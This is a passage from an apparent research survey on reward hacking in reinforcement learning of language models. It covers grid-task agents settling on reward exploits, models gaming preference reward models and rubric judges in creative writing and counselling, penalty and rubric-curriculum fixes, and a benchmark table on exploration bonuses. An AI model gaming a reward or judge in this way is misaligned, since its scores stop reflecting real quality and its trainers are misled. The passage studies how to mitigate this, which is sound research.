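More exploration does not necessarily lead a model away from an exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning on small grid tasks settled on strategies that exploited the reward. A prompt telling the models to consider unexplored areas and question whether the obvious move was best increased exploration at first, but only delayed the exploitative strategy. A large entropy bonus made the models' output incoherent.

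### Tasks without a checker

No program can check whether a story is good or a counsellor's reply is helpful. For such tasks, designers often use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between answers, or a language model that judges answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Both are proxies for quality, and a model can learn to exploit them during training even without an exploration bonus.

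Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. To fix this, Guerreiro added penalties similar to those in *PokeRL*, except that a language model writes them during training. It periodically checks the answers for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward, and a judge applies the resulting penalties. The penalties allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results.

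Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found a similar problem with a fixed rubric for short stories. The judge's scores rose almost to their maximum while the quality of the stories, as measured by a different judge, stopped improving. The trained model repeated phrases more often, and some stories contained stray non-English words. The researchers got better results by having the judge compare pairs of stories on individual criteria and adding a new criterion every 100 steps.

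They also tested this method with an exploration bonus modelled on that of Tuyls and colleagues. For the first two benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won against the original, and for the third it shows a score out of 100.

| Training | Creative Writing V3 | FictionBench | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing rubric | 69.3 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
| With exploration bonus | 48.9 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
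| With exploration and usefulness bonuses | 51.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 |

The exploration bonus lowered both win rates and slightly raised the third score. Motwani and colleagues write that the added bonuses sometimes bring strong gains, but their win rates do not support this. The drop on Creative Writing V3 is hard to interpret because changing the order of the criteria alone gave results from 51.4 to 72.1. The FictionBench result is clearer because every order they tried scored at least 73.9.

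One likely reason for the difference from maths is that novelty is harder to separate from error. A checker can reject an unusual proof with the wrong answer, but a judge may score an unusual story too highly because it has seen few like it. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how models exploit a reward model's confident errors, and warns that each added reward gives the model something else to exploit. Capping a novelty bonus at a fraction of the judge's score would not prevent this, because the score itself may be too high. Tuyls and colleagues list as an open problem how to explore without verifiable rewards and without increasing reward hacking.
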